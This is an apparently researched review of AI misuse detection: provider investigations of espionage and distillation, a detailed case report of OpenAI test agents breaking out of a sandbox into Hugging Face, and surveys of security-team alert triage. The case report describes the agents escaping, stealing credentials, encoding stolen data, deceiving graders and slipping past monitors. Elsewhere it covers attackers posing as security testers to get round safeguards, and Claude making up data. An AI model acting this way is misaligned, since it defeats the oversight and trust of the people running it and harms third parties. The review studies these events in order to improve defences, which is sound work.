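Providers also watch accounts. Anthropic's investigators have used payment methods, internet addresses, disposable email addresses and the timing of requests. This is user behaviour analytics applied to customers instead of staff, and it too works poorly on accounts with little history, which is a problem because a fraudster can open an account just before using it. Account details are more useful for linking accounts. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same owner, and hundreds that also send similar prompts at the same times are probably part of one operation.

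### A break-in made of routine requests

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows why a provider has to look at requests together. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group it believes is Chinese state-sponsored using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

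The attackers' software divided each break-in into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might list the services on a network, while another checked whether a password worked. The operators claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own because real testers ask for the same things.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are five times as likely as other customers to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the odds that a customer is an attacker to only about 1 to 2,000, so a classifier that blocked it would mostly block honest customers. If one customer makes five different requests of this kind, and each is independent evidence, the odds rise to about 1 to 3.

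The requests are not really independent, since a professional tester may make all five. But a tester is much less likely to work on dozens of organisations in several countries at once, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Anthropic said it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping an early-detection system. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly its detectors caught the campaign.

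Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case. They did not report how often its analysis was wrong. During the attacks, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so investigators have good reason to check its work.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to them, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

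That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a business customer. The individual prompts could look innocent too. One asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. It became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Investigators then used request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, to trace the accounts to particular researchers.

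Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns had run, but it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic responded by building classifiers for this kind of traffic, sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, and tightening checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most.

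These measures did not stop the copying. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba alone. That is over nine times the February total for all three developers, although better detection may explain some of the increase. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another pool.

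One of the September cases would have been almost impossible to find by examining accounts one at a time. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, and the requests came from real people with real tasks, so neither the number nor the content of an account's requests would have looked odd.

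Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them individually. It also has Claude summarise its internal reasoning before responding, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. This helps even when detection fails, as do CaMeL's restrictions on what an agent can do.

Google described similar attempts in the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). TechInformed reported that they included a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Google said its systems caught the prompts in real time, according to longform.social's *Google fears massive attempt to clone Gemini AI through model extraction* (2026). Google also disabled accounts associated with the activity it reported.

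### Careless users and outside tips

Some operations came to light through what their operators typed. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two clusters of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A classifier trained to spot propaganda might have missed these reports, even though they described the operation in detail.

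Other users made the same mistake. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably from China, who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. The people behind three Iranian operations in Anthropic's September report used virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers to disguise their location, but repeatedly named their employers in conversation. More disciplined operators would not reveal such details, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless ones.

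Outside information can also start an investigation. After a tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic removed an account that a Russian-speaking operator used to prepare news for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In August, OpenAI began investigating some AI-generated social media posts and found a much broader Russian operation, described in its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI then banned the accounts.

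A blocked request sometimes leads to a wider investigation. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every other exchange about the proposal. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic investigated further because it was worried about a military institute's involvement. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

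| Case | Signal the company described | What is known of its length | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code | Sustained activity | Start not stated | Bans over ten days, notices to targets |
| Copying of Claude by three developers | Shared payments, timing and metadata | Start not stated | New classifiers, shared indicators, tighter account checks |
| Copying of Gemini | Cluster of over 100,000 prompts | Caught in real time | Disabled accounts |
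| Radio news in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | Daily output, start not stated | Account removal, new automated detection |
| Platform for virus researchers | Blocked request | Start not stated | Bans, but the operator returned within days |
| Research centre in Latin America | Operators' reports to a superior | Active by May 2026, announced in October | Bans, information to authorities |

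The gaps in the third column matter because a detector that stops an operation in its first week is far more useful than one that finds it after a year, and readers cannot tell from most of these accounts which happened.

### How far to trust the companies' records

Published cases include only misuse that somebody caught. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report and that they are not typical misuse. Readers therefore cannot tell from these cases what share of misuse the company detects.

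A provider could estimate that share from outside tips. If outsiders reported ten operations and the provider's own detectors had already flagged six, recall would be about 60%. The Central African radio operation would probably count as a miss, since the tip helped start Anthropic's review. But outside researchers mainly notice operations that leave public traces, so this estimate would not cover private misuse such as weapons research.

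False alarms are also hard to assess. Anthropic gave a rough indication when it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search was aimed at the most worrying customers, and somebody still had to judge which projects were dangerous.

The companies also benefit from some of their findings. In a February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthened the case for US restrictions on chip exports, which it already supported and which would hold back the rivals it was accusing. In June, OpenAI, which needs data centres, reported a Chinese campaign that blamed them for higher electricity prices. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* said in its headline that the campaign "achieved basically nothing". These interests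 give the companies a reason to publish some cases and not others, though they don't make the findings false.

A common complaint is that nobody can check AI companies' claims about misuse. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who accused Anthropic of making claims that "cannot be verified" and the press of repeating them uncritically. The complaint applies to Anthropic's November 2025 report, which named no victims and listed no internet addresses or other technical traces that outside researchers could look for. Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses this by listing domains and internet addresses for many cases.

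The copying accusations remain hard to check because much of the evidence is metadata that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic said other firms had seen the same activity in some cases. None of the three developers accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Just Security notes that three leading US developers, including OpenAI, reported such extraction that month. Their reports provide some corroboration, though all three compete with the accused companies. Google (2026) also described extraction attempts by private companies "all over the world", so the problem is probably not confined to China.

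Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic draws the line at covert copying on an industrial scale without permission, usually through fake accounts. This definition depends on how a company obtains the outputs, so records of accounts and payments are suitable evidence for it. They are much weaker evidence for Anthropic's further claim that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on copying. That claim would require evidence of how much the copied outputs improved their models.

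Independent checks have supported parts of some other cases. Anthropic's September report describes Russian spies who attacked hotel guests through the hotels' WiFi, and Microsoft had published its own findings on this method in July. In the August case, OpenAI accused a supposed Israeli research institute of being part of a Russian operation. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliates, but the institute denied OpenAI's accusation.

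Google can do some of this checking itself. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the use of Gemini and on break-ins that Google's Mandiant staff investigated for victims. Google can therefore compare what attackers asked of its model with what they did to their targets. Anthropic acknowledged in its espionage report that it could see only the use of Claude.

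Without such a comparison, investigators may have to rely on what the attackers wrote about themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave the Latin American operation a Category 5 rating, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The operators claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but people reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate.

### Resold access and models that nobody monitors

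A reseller opens accounts with a provider and sells access to other people, so the provider does not know who is using them. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A baseline for that account would average the behaviour of all those customers. One customer used it to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application about how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifiers did not block the work, which focused on weakening the virus and had legitimate uses. Anthropic linked the account to a group of accounts it had already banned because they shared proxies, or relay computers.

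Stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, create a similar problem. One French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month, relying only on stolen keys for access to AI. The attacker's software rotated between the keys, so its requests blended in with the owners' own. As in Flynt's simulated telephone scam, the log showed the victim, here the key's owner, as the user.

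Bans often have only a temporary effect. The operator of the platform for virus researchers regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep the content of conversations. Detection made Claude less useful to the researchers, but their chikungunya research continued.

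Users may also switch models without being banned. Anthropic says that employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy its Fable model's cybersecurity skills because the safeguards got in the way. They switched to an older Claude model and one from another US company, which they considered less well protected.

Once a user has downloaded an openly available model, its developer cannot see the requests, link the accounts or ban anyone. One person in China, whom Anthropic linked to military research, used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets and also ran a separate model on a private network. Anthropic could investigate only the part of the project that used Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. If the riskiest stages move to private models, the records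 of monitored services could show misuse falling while total misuse rises.

### Privacy of the people who use these services

This monitoring also covers innocent customers. To protect them, Clio leaves personal details out of the descriptions and removes small groups. Another language model then grades each group's summary from 1, for text that contains names or other direct identifiers, to 5, for text with only general details.

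*CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from this kind of output. If a group must contain at least 50 conversations, someone could write 49 fake ones resembling a victim's and create a group that passes the test but contains only one real person. Requiring a minimum number of users makes this harder, but resellers routinely open thousands of accounts. The final check also relies on one language model to catch another's mistakes, and both may miss the same detail.

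Aggregation does not protect people under investigation. Anthropic's September report quotes a person in Bangladesh who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", so Anthropic needed access to that person's own words. Few readers will object to this when the case involves deliberate disinformation. The Moonshot case is more troubling because Moonshot's customers believed they were using its model and had not chosen to send anything to Anthropic. Their requests included login details for several companies and records from surveillance cameras that had tracked one person. Anthropic described these requests in its report without naming the customers. In its biology cases, it also withheld the names of scientists and institutions, on the grounds that identifying them could expose them to harm.

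Zero data retention protects customers much more fully, and a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on it. But it prevents investigators from reading old conversations when they become suspicious. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention and identity checks on users. It already asks the holders of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity, which means collecting more personal information.

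As a compromise, a provider could delete conversations and keep only payment details and request times. It could still link fraudulent accounts, but its investigators would have trouble discovering that a series of routine technical requests together amounted to a break-in.

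## Case report: the July 2026 intrusion through Hugging Face's dataset pipeline

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face through the software that processes its users' datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed accounts. The companies have different interests and their records agree on several points, so the evidence is better than in most cases that an AI company describes alone.

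The agents used datasets to take over Hugging Face's machines, not to change how a model behaves, so a filter for poisoned training data would have checked for the wrong kind of attack.

### Two alerts before the break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking and ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents could still download software packages from an internal server.

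In May, agents in training that were stuck on impossible tasks began leaving each other messages on that server, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. By 26 May some were using it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On Saturday 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

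A port sweep is a good reason to suspect an intruder in an ordinary office, but it is roughly what one would expect in a hacking test, and the staff had correctly identified where this one came from. That did not settle whether the test allowed it. The agents were supposed to attack the software in their assigned tasks, not OpenAI's network. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The decision is hard to judge because OpenAI did not report how many similar alerts its tests produce. If nearly all of them were harmless, the advice was more reasonable than it now looks.

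The agents' traffic crashed the package server late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and started a rebuilt version. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July.

The agents were still running after these repairs, with the same tasks and the same reasons to look for another flaw. The repairs would have been sensible if an outsider had broken in once. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

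### A weekend inside Hugging Face

On Thursday 9 July the agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, and used it as a base. On Saturday 11 July they uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing software reveal credentials and later run the agents' commands. They used stolen credentials to spread through Hugging Face's internal systems.

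Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack in detail. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of that reconstruction.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the sandbox, building a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
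| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entry and spread to internal systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

About two-thirds of the actions took place over the weekend. The agents ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 UTC on Saturday. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access across several clusters, or groups of machines.

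According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face uses a language model to triage the output of its anomaly detectors, and it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. Canale's simulation had suggested that correlating signals helps most with attacks that, like this one, cross several layers of a company's systems.

However, the software did not get anyone's attention quickly. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), another summary of the timeline, reports that an AI agent successfully correlated the signals, but that the system misjudged the severity and did not page the on-call staff. Waizel's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), written for the security vendor Cato Networks, gives the same account. According to noze's summary, however, the correlation itself failed during the attack. Hugging Face's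 own disclosure fits ZenML's account better, though the agent may have correlated the signals only late in the attack.

Neither the disclosure nor these three summaries give the time of the first alert or identify who saw it, so they leave out the most useful number in the case, the delay between the alert and the response. The agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's machines at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. Their last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. An alert about activity inside the company's systems therefore cannot have gone unanswered for more than about 58 hours. Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that staff recognised it on the Monday.

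Weaker signals may have appeared before the weekend. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, wrote for the security training organisation SANS that the agents' reconnaissance appeared as separate probes, none suspicious enough to escalate. On the Friday, an agent also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and checked that they worked, and each check would have looked like an ordinary login.

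Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, because the attack moved quickly. The agents had held administrator rights for more than a day by the time the company cut access on Monday.

Faster paging would not have helped if the software had still rated the attack as minor, so another change that ZenML describes may matter more. Hugging Face added critical alerts for particular kinds of behaviour and a tool that flags credentials used from unexpected places. If these alerts go straight to a person, they resemble the fixed policy in Canale's simulation, which sent the most serious signals to analysts regardless of the language model's output.

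### How OpenAI learned of the attack

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls, which are requests to the systems that control what each account or program may do. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They had also taken full control of a machine and created an administrator account.

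The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems, which made OpenAI realise that its agents were probably responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). During its investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents used to store files.

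OpenAI's detectors therefore did not identify the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert that led to the discovery came six days after the attack ended and concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems. The company says this activity played no part in the attack, and some of it came from a different model. Without that alert, Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack from the server name, but OpenAI would have learned of it later.

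OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It had previously focused this monitoring on models that staff used for programming, not on research tests. The company says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Part of its evidence is that the agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's graders.

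The claim is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after studying the incident, so it knew what to look for. It did not publish a false-positive rate. It had received the port-sweep alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so another alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently.

New response rules address this problem more directly. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after the chain-of-thought monitors flag something concerning. If the paged teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Had OpenAI applied these limits to the alert on 19 July, it would have stopped the runs at about 13:00, before the agents read the 956 secrets. On 27 June, staff let the run continue without establishing that it was safe, whereas they are now expected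 to stop unless they can rule out a real problem. The rule will interrupt some legitimate research, and how often will depend on the monitors' false-positive rate.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After Hugging Face cut off access, investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from the base on Modal's servers and compared them with the company's own records to find out what the agents had done. They identified about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters, figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Reading them all by hand was impractical, so the company had language-model agents build a timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from distractions. The company says this took hours instead of days.

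Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The analysis required sending the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

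Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. GLM-5.2 helped work out how the agents had disguised their data and recover the key. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that the agents had taken, because the rest were in a form that the search could not read.

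This is good evidence that language models can be useful in an investigation, since decoded secrets are easy to check. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the reconstruction is accurate, because Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for the models' analysis. The logs were also confusing. Lee writes that they contained agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Where investigators could not tell the difference, Hugging Face rebuilt the systems from clean copies, roughly a third of its infrastructure in all. The company's safety therefore depended less on the analysis being correct.

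### Safeguards that block defenders

Hugging Face described the refusals as an asymmetry, because its attacker followed no usage policy while its investigators had to comply with one. This was true here because OpenAI had switched off its own models' safeguards for the test, and it would also be true of a criminal using an open-weight model.

If providers allowed this work whenever a user claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers could make the same claim. The attackers who used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to be working for security companies, and a provider cannot check such a claim from the text of a request. Hugging Face itself said that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

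Providers can instead verify defenders in advance. Waizel points to programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that give approved security teams broader access. Cato Networks belongs to both and has a commercial interest in promoting them. These programmes let a provider judge the user as well as the request, but approval during an emergency may come too late. An approved user still has to send sensitive evidence to another company.

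Hugging Face recommends that organisations have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. Lee agrees, arguing that a procedure for requesting exceptions is not an adequate fallback. This is sound advice for organisations that have the resources to follow it. But Hugging Face specialises in running open models, and a hospital or small manufacturer might struggle to run one during an attack. Either could arrange in advance for an outside firm to run the model, though the evidence would then leave its control.

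### Did detection work?

Two security vendors have drawn opposite conclusions from the intrusion. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, by Vectra AI, which sells detection software, presents the case as a success for correlation, noting that the two companies involved in the incident caught the activity independently. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* lists ignoring alerts from triggered defences as a classic mistake by Hugging Face.

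The favourable reading has some support. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and cut it off before OpenAI made contact. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or the software it distributes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the company's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, although the agents still obtained one object containing 136 keys.

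But detection probably failed to stop the agents before they had taken what they were looking for. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. By Sunday evening they had downloaded one 731-megabyte file of private CyberGym data twice. They also copied four private code repositories.

"Ignored" still seems the wrong word for what happened at Hugging Face. On the better-supported account, the software did not page anyone, so it may be that nobody saw the warning and dismissed it. The word fits OpenAI's response on 27 June somewhat better, though its staff did investigate that alert. At both companies a detector flagged real hostile activity, but software at Hugging Face and staff at OpenAI then misjudged how serious it was.

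A study that counts an attack as detected once there is an alert would rate Hugging Face's system a full success, even if nobody read the alert all weekend. Measuring the time until somebody acts on the alert would have revealed this weakness.

### A noisy attacker

The agents were not very stealthy. On the Saturday they averaged more than five actions a minute, and most of their actions over the whole campaign failed. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, describes agents that repeated steps that had already worked, filled logs with incoherent text and left behind the keys to files they had encrypted. OpenAI found that its models tried to hide cheating from the automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

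The intruders compressed and encoded commands and stolen data, which defeated the simple log search, and they sent much of their traffic through well-known public services, where it attracted less suspicion. These measures disguised what they were sending but not how much they were doing. A spy with the same stolen credentials could have used them a few times a day during office hours, leaving the detectors much less activity to correlate.

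The agents were also fairly careful to avoid damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that they made every destructive request to the cloud systems as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A detector that relied on deleted files or broken services would therefore have found little.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists repeated actions and invented log entries among the signs of an AI-driven attack. These are useful for now, but many of the signs come from agents losing track of their work or failing to coordinate. Better agents will make fewer of these mistakes, so a detector that relies on them will become less effective.

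Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, since agents cannot easily distinguish them from real ones. OpenAI is also adding these tripwires. They suit an attacker that tries every credential it finds. Employees have no reason to use a fake credential, so almost every alert should be real, which largely avoids the base-rate problem. Unlike a baseline, tripwires can catch an attacker whose behaviour otherwise looks normal. They can still fail if the attacker never finds the fakes or learns to recognise them.

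One intrusion cannot show how often detectors like Hugging Face's succeed. The company's disclosure does not include the number of false alarms the system raised that month, and nobody can count the intrusions it missed. The attacker was also unusual, since it was a large group of highly persistent agents, with safeguards removed, pursuing the answers to a test. The case does show that a system combining anomaly detection with language-model triage can detect a real attack by AI agents, and that detection may not be enough to stop it.

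## Surveys and interviews with security teams

Surveys and interviews cover many more security teams than Hugging Face's, but they record what people believe about their detectors rather than how well the detectors work. Security vendors pay for many of the surveys.

### What "99% false positives" means

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's alerts. They also interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. The 99% in the title comes from a remark by one lead analyst, not a measurement. The analyst said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

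Even taken literally, the remark is about precision, the share of alarms that are real, and not the false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, even a fairly good detector can have a precision of only 1%.

The analysts also used "false positive" loosely. Sometimes they meant a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security had happened. One customer apparently sold folding tables, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. Often, though, they meant what one of them called a benign trigger, where the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the cause is harmless. For example, one team received a flood of accurate alerts about outdated versions of Java, which many companies keep for business reasons. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. A better-written signature would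 stop the table alarms, but stopping the Java alerts would require telling the software which risks each company had accepted.

In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools "frequently produce false positive results" and two disagreed. Some also gave figures, which varied widely. One said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

The researchers recruited people through senior managers, not at random, and only two survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. The study therefore mainly records how analysts saw signatures and hand-written rules before language models arrived. It also gives an example of what can happen when people stop trusting alarms. In 2013, a new detector at the US retailer Target spotted the malware that was stealing customers' card details. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where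 nobody acted on it.

### How many alerts a team receives

Recent figures for the number of alerts security teams receive each day differ by a factor of about 30. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) gives a figure of more than 3,000 for an enterprise and cites a 2025 SANS survey in which two-thirds of teams could not keep up with their alerts. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of roughly 100, based on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts, published that survey.

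Both figures could be right. A small company receives fewer alerts than a bank, and the count also depends on which stage of the process it covers. Experts who advised Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished the alerts that individual tools produce from the alarms that a SIEM raises after combining them. At ten minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 500 hours of work a day, so very few teams could examine each one.

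Overloaded analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole categories of alert, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity scores that tools assign, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of research. The review warns that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Suppression can be useful, since careful tuning greatly improved the detectors in Canale's simulation, but a rule written in a hurry to clear a backlog may hide real attacks for years.

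### What teams say about AI triage

Estimates of how many security teams use AI depend heavily on the question asked. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers AI and machine learning in general. The main survey had 444 respondents, and SOC analysts were the largest group (SANS, 2026). *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the threat-intelligence vendor Flashpoint that asked specifically about AI agents.

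| Survey | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crowley, for SANS | Any AI or machine-learning tool | 79% |
| Crowley, for SANS | AI built into a defined workflow | 36% |
| Kohgadai, for Prophet Security | AI running in the SOC | 40% |
| Palmer, on Flashpoint's survey | AI agents in active defence | 25% |

The gap between 79% and 36% suggests that many analysts use AI on their own initiative, without an agreed way to check its output. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's AI tools without customising them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. One of Canale's triage models missed more attacks when it had no information about people's roles and habits, which an uncustomised tool may also lack.

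Among teams already using AI in Prophet Security's survey, 72% said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. But faster investigation can also mean missed attacks. In Canale's simulation, unrestricted triage removed most false alarms but also hid many of the attacks that the software had detected. A team in that position would notice the time it had saved but not the attacks it had missed. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by Darktrace, which sells defensive AI, in which 96% of respondents said that defensive AI significantly improves their capabilities.

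For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they delegated more to the models, they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks that people would miss by relying too much on the models. They put more blame on their own organisations, which they felt were not ready, than on the models. Many still expected to adopt the technology because competitors would.

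The interviewers partly prompted the worry about over-reliance by including it among five risks they defined and asked each participant to rate. They deliberately left out prompt injection and data poisoning, yet participants kept raising both, which is better evidence of what practitioners worry about. Models improved a great deal over those 16 months, so some of the early criticisms may be out of date.

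Many teams want a person to check the model's verdicts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on 14 months of fieldwork with an AI agent in a university's SOC, argues that analysts are unlikely to accept such a system's output without verifying it. How much this helps depends on the analysts' skill, which researchers have rarely measured. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each pointed to a true security problem. The employees answered correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification.

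Twelve people are too few to set a human benchmark for AI, and the 83% figure does not separate wrongly dismissed attacks from wrongly escalated false alarms. The poor justifications are still a reason to be cautious about interviews, because analysts who cannot explain a decision about one alarm may not reliably describe how they work in general. Such justifications also matter for any company that plans to train a triage model on its analysts' written reasons.

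### Baselines for AI agents

Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural detection, published a survey of security professionals on 5 November 2026. More than 81% said their organisations relied on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*). When asked how effectively their organisations could establish and maintain baselines for AI agents, 46% answered "not at all effective" (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*) and about two in five answered very or extremely effective.

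These answers are oddly polarised. At most about one in seven respondents chose anything in between, although one would expect most organisations to be partly successful at a new and difficult task. Respondents may have had different things in mind. A company whose agents each do one narrow job on a schedule could reasonably call its baselines very effective, while one whose agents choose their own steps faces the difficulties described earlier. Some of the optimistic respondents may also be mistaken, since a company can have a baseline for its agents without testing whether it would expose a hijacked agent.

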